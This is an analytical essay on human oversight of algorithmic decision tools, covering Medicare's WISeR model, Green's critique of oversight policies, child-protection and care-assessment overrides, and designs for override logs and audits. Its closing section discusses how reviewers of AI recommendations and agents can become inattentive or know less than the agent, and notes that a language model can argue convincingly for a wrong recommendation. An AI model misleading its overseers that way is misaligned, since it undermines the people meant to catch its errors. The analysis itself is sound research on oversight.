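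Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician has to review every refusal, but the company making the decisions earns a share of what Medicare saves. The payment starts from the average regional cost of the service and falls if the company's decisions are late or inaccurate. The company gets nothing for a refusal that is reversed on appeal or after the provider resubmits the request.

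That last safeguard is weak if few providers contest refusals. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and makes 100 wrong ones. If providers get 20 of those reversed, the company loses $2,000 but keeps the $8,000 it earned from the other 80. CMS's audits matter more because they can include refusals that nobody has challenged.

A House committee voted in September 2025 to block funding for Medicare's WISeR model, but the final spending law left out the provision, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026) reports that a resolution to overturn WISeR was waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026.

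### Oversight as false comfort

All these rules assume that a person can spot a bad result. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes this. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, fourteen emphasised that staff kept their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

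Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice, and they usually reject advice in the wrong cases. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

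Green then argues that oversight rules do harm by making poor tools acceptable. Officials who can point to a human in the loop face fewer questions about whether they should use the tool. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to change them.

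The people who oversee a tool may also take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

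Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. But Australia's care assessors are in a similar position, since their department has blamed wrong funding levels on the answers they enter.

### Replies to Green

The Colorado child protection trial is good evidence that people do not always use algorithms poorly. Green wrote before its results came out, and he acknowledged that Allegheny's staff had caught many wrong scores. Grimon and Mills think it was important in Colorado that staff had information the tool lacked and that they decided in groups, with larger teams making fairer use of the score. But extra information is not enough, because judges also know things that a risk score leaves out and, on Green's evidence, they still override badly.

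He recommends changing or abandoning a tool that ignores something important. That is right when the form leaves out a common need, but no form can list every rare one. An agency also has to learn what its tool is missing, and overrides are one way to do that.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) likewise recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails. An agency could meet both demands and still let staff override the tool if it had evidence that their overrides helped.

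*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times. The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide alone, with advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with advice from a "generic" AI that used both. They told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

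Participants followed the generic and fair versions equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic version from discriminating. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment was large and randomised, but it did not test the main reason for letting a care assessor override the software, which is that the assessor may have relevant information the software lacks. Participants never met the applicants, and the generic AI had all the facts they had. The fair AI lacked only gender and nationality, which participants were not supposed to use. Participants were also paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic models had been more accurate in testing. The results are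 strong evidence that people do not reliably correct a biased tool when they have nothing legitimate to add. They are much weaker evidence about assessors who do have something to add, such as having just heard that a man was found in the road at night.

### What an override needs

Without authority to change the result, an assessor can only alter the answers entered into the software or ask someone else to act. That authority must include permission to reopen the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man who lost his Australian visa because someone recorded a tribunal's ruling without the reason for it, and software then cancelled the visa unlawfully. His lawyer sent the department the full ruling, but staff did not check it against the computer's decision. In one reply, staff said that a decision could not be reviewed once made. The department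 took more than two months to correct the error, during which the family had no income.

That is one case, but the need for authority to override hardly depends on statistics. Whether that authority improves decisions varies. Staff in Colorado used it well, while probation officers' overrides have often made risk scales less accurate.

Moderately strong evidence favours the best-supported explanation for that difference, which is that some staff had information the tool lacked. Child protection staff had heard an allegation that was not in the model's data, whereas probation officers had already scored most of what they knew. But the settings also differed in other ways, and no study has randomly given extra information to some staff but not others.

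Time is harder to assess. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a guide to designing oversight, gives the example of software that rates job applicants, where overseers might miss poor ratings because they have many applicants and little time for each. This is plausible, and English social workers took shortcuts when they had fixed deadlines. But neither source measures how much more time would help. Colorado's teams had only minutes per family and still made better choices with the score, perhaps because it saved them from searching through records. An agency might therefore gain as much from making the file easier to read as from lengthening the appointment.

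Staff also need protection from penalties for reasonable overrides. Allegheny's screeners described going along with scores they doubted because they feared overriding too often. In interviews and workshops after the European experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. These accounts agree, but each study drew on only 13 volunteers, and neither can show how many decisions would change if the pressure stopped. Protection should also cover an assessor who accepts a low score or lowers an award. If she can only get into trouble for being too strict, she has a reason to raise everyone's award.

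Finally, staff need to learn what happened to the people they assessed. An assessor who raises 30 awards a year and never hears about those people again can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones. Allegheny's screeners had this problem even before the county introduced its tool. But neither the Colorado trial nor the Allegheny studies varied how much staff learnt about outcomes, so the case for feedback depends mainly on reasoning. Poor feedback could even make overrides worse. For example, if managers tell staff only about people who came to harm after a low award, staff will become more generous whether or not their earlier decisions were sound.

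### Five designs

Agencies can give people the power to correct a tool in several ways, and can combine them.

| Design | Where it fits best | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override with written reasons | The assessor often knows something the tool doesn't | Staff may override too freely, or avoid it because of the paperwork | A trial in Colorado for free discretion; interviews in Allegheny for the effect of paperwork |
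| Capped override | The tool makes frequent but small errors | It can't fix a large error | Mostly arithmetic |
| Exception panel | Errors are rare and can wait | Delay, and unequal access to help with a request | Large transplant registries, but mainly before-and-after comparisons |
| Second assessor | Judgements vary and mistakes are costly | Expense, or automatic agreement | Indirect, from team decisions in child protection |
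| Random audit of accepted results | The agency doesn't know how often its tool is wrong | It corrects only the cases it samples | Standard sampling theory |

Written reasons are useful as a record, but little evidence shows that they make people think harder. In Philadelphia, requiring doctors to respond to a drug alert had no clear effect on their orders. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice is more promising, and Green cites experiments in which this improved results. A care agency could have the assessor record the level she would choose, then show her the tool's level and let her keep or change her choice. The file would then contain both her first opinion and the final decision.

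A second assessor can make overriding worthwhile even if the first is careless. In the earlier example, overrides corrected 50 errors per 1,000 applicants but spoiled 90 right results, so accuracy fell from 90 to 86 per cent. If a colleague had to visit the applicant and agree to each override, and confirmed 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones, 40 corrections and 27 mistakes would remain, and accuracy would rise to 91.3 per cent. The agency would pay for 140 extra visits, rather than the 1,000 needed to visit every applicant again. But if the colleague approved nine out of ten overrides regardless of merit, accuracy would be only 86.4 per cent.

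For home care, the evidence best supports letting assessors override the tool when they can name a decisive fact that the form omits, with a second opinion on large changes. An exception panel could then concentrate on cases where the assessor and the second reviewer disagree. Every version also needs a random audit, because the other four designs produce information only about results that someone has questioned.

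### What an override log can reveal

A useful override log contains the original answers, the tool's result, the new result, the fact that justified the change, the names of those who made it, and what later happened to the person. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithms in college advising, similarly recommends recording the algorithm's output and how advisers interpreted and acted on it.

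Patterns in the log can help locate faults. If overrides double after a software update, the update may contain a mistake. If they cluster among people with one diagnosis, the formula may handle that diagnosis badly, as Arkansas's software did with cerebral palsy. Allegheny's staff often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, so the county might have found its database fault sooner by asking staff why.

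Counting the reasons for overrides is only the first step in correcting a tool. Suppose an agency assesses 10,000 people and overrides 300 results, 90 of them because the person wanders at night. If a random sample suggests that 500 of the 10,000 wander at night, staff overrode the result for only 18 per cent of them. The tool may already have given the other 410 enough help, or their assessors may never have asked about wandering. The agency has to check some of those 410 files before deciding how many points to add for wandering.

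Override logs are also likely to omit awards that are too generous, because assessors have little reason to challenge them and applicants have even less. An agency that adjusted its formula using overrides alone could therefore push awards steadily upwards.

A low override rate is no proof of accuracy. In the terms of the break-even rule,

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose staff at two agencies never override a correct result. The first agency's tool errs in 2 per cent of cases, and staff correct every error. The second agency's tool errs in 20 per cent of cases, and staff correct one error in ten. Both agencies have an override rate of 2 per cent, but out of 1,000 people, the first leaves nobody on the wrong level and the second leaves 180.

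A random audit can distinguish them. Each agency could ask independent assessors to re-examine a random 100 of its 980 accepted results without seeing the tool's result. If the assessors find 12 errors, the true error rate among accepted results is probably between 7 and 20 per cent. If they find none, it is probably below about 4 per cent.

Regulators can misread override rates too. Green notes that some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. This test could identify employers whose staff approve results without reading them, but it would also count against an excellent tool, since staff would have good reason to agree with it. Staff might then override some correct results to prove their independence.

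### Whether overrides bring back inconsistency

Agencies often adopt binding tools because different assessors gave similar people different awards. Overrides will bring back some of this variation, and it may not be random. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose software flags uncertain predictions for human review. In the most troubling case, the software predicts that an applicant will probably repay, but the lender refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often to members of one group, human review leaves that group worse off than the software alone would have.

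But forbidding overrides doesn't make decisions consistent either, because assessors still choose the answers and may adjust them in ways the file doesn't show. An agency that records overrides can at least see how they vary.

An agency can limit inconsistency by treating overrides as precedents. Once it accepts night-time wandering as a reason for more care, it can publish the decision without the person's name and tell every office to apply it. It can also send the same 50 files to several assessors, compare their decisions, and check whether override rates differ by race, sex or region after allowing for need. If assessors keep giving the same reason for overrides, the agency should add it to the form. America's national liver board works partly this way, through its published guidance.

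Green objects that oversight policies demand both fixed rules and discretion without acknowledging that the two conflict. An agency can reduce the conflict by specifying when each applies. It can require the tool's result to stand unless the assessor identifies a relevant fact that the tool did not use. A general feeling that the award is too low would not count. Assessors would still disagree about some cases, but they would all be deciding whether the tool had left out a relevant fact.

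### Recommendations from AI systems

A person who approves an AI system's recommendations is in much the same position as an insurer's coordinator or an Australian delegate. The lessons about employers should apply here too, because they don't depend on the software. A reviewer will be reluctant to disagree if her manager counts disagreements against her. A high approval rate may mean that the system is good or that she has stopped reading the recommendations.

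Better systems may also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI. With higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Inattentive reviewers are less likely to catch an occasional serious error, and the break-even rule requires them to be more selective about overrides as the system improves.

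*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists changing the input as a normal way to intervene, along with overwriting a decision or passing it to someone else. Rewording a request is sensible when an AI assistant has misunderstood it, but changing an accurate answer in a benefits system makes the record false. An organisation that uses AI recommendations for benefits decisions should therefore keep every version of the input and output.

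Override logs may be less useful for generative AI than for a scoring tool. CARE produces the same score whenever the answers are the same, so one well-documented error can reveal a fault that affects many people. A language model may respond differently to the same file, and its supplier may replace it before anyone has analysed the overrides. Unlike a scoring tool, it can also write a convincing argument for a wrong recommendation.

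The differences are greatest for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, those who monitor and intervene in exceptions, and those who set goals and review overall performance. It points out that all these arrangements were designed for software that gives a person a result to consider. A care assessor often has information her tool lacks because she has met the applicant. Someone supervising an agent may have less information than the agent about the files it has read and the steps it has taken, so she lacks the advantage that seems to have helped staff in Colorado.

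A programmer can also test an agent's code within minutes, whereas a care agency may wait months to learn whether someone was safe at home. But research on how people supervise AI in practice is at an early stage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that most earlier work is either conceptual or based on controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks.
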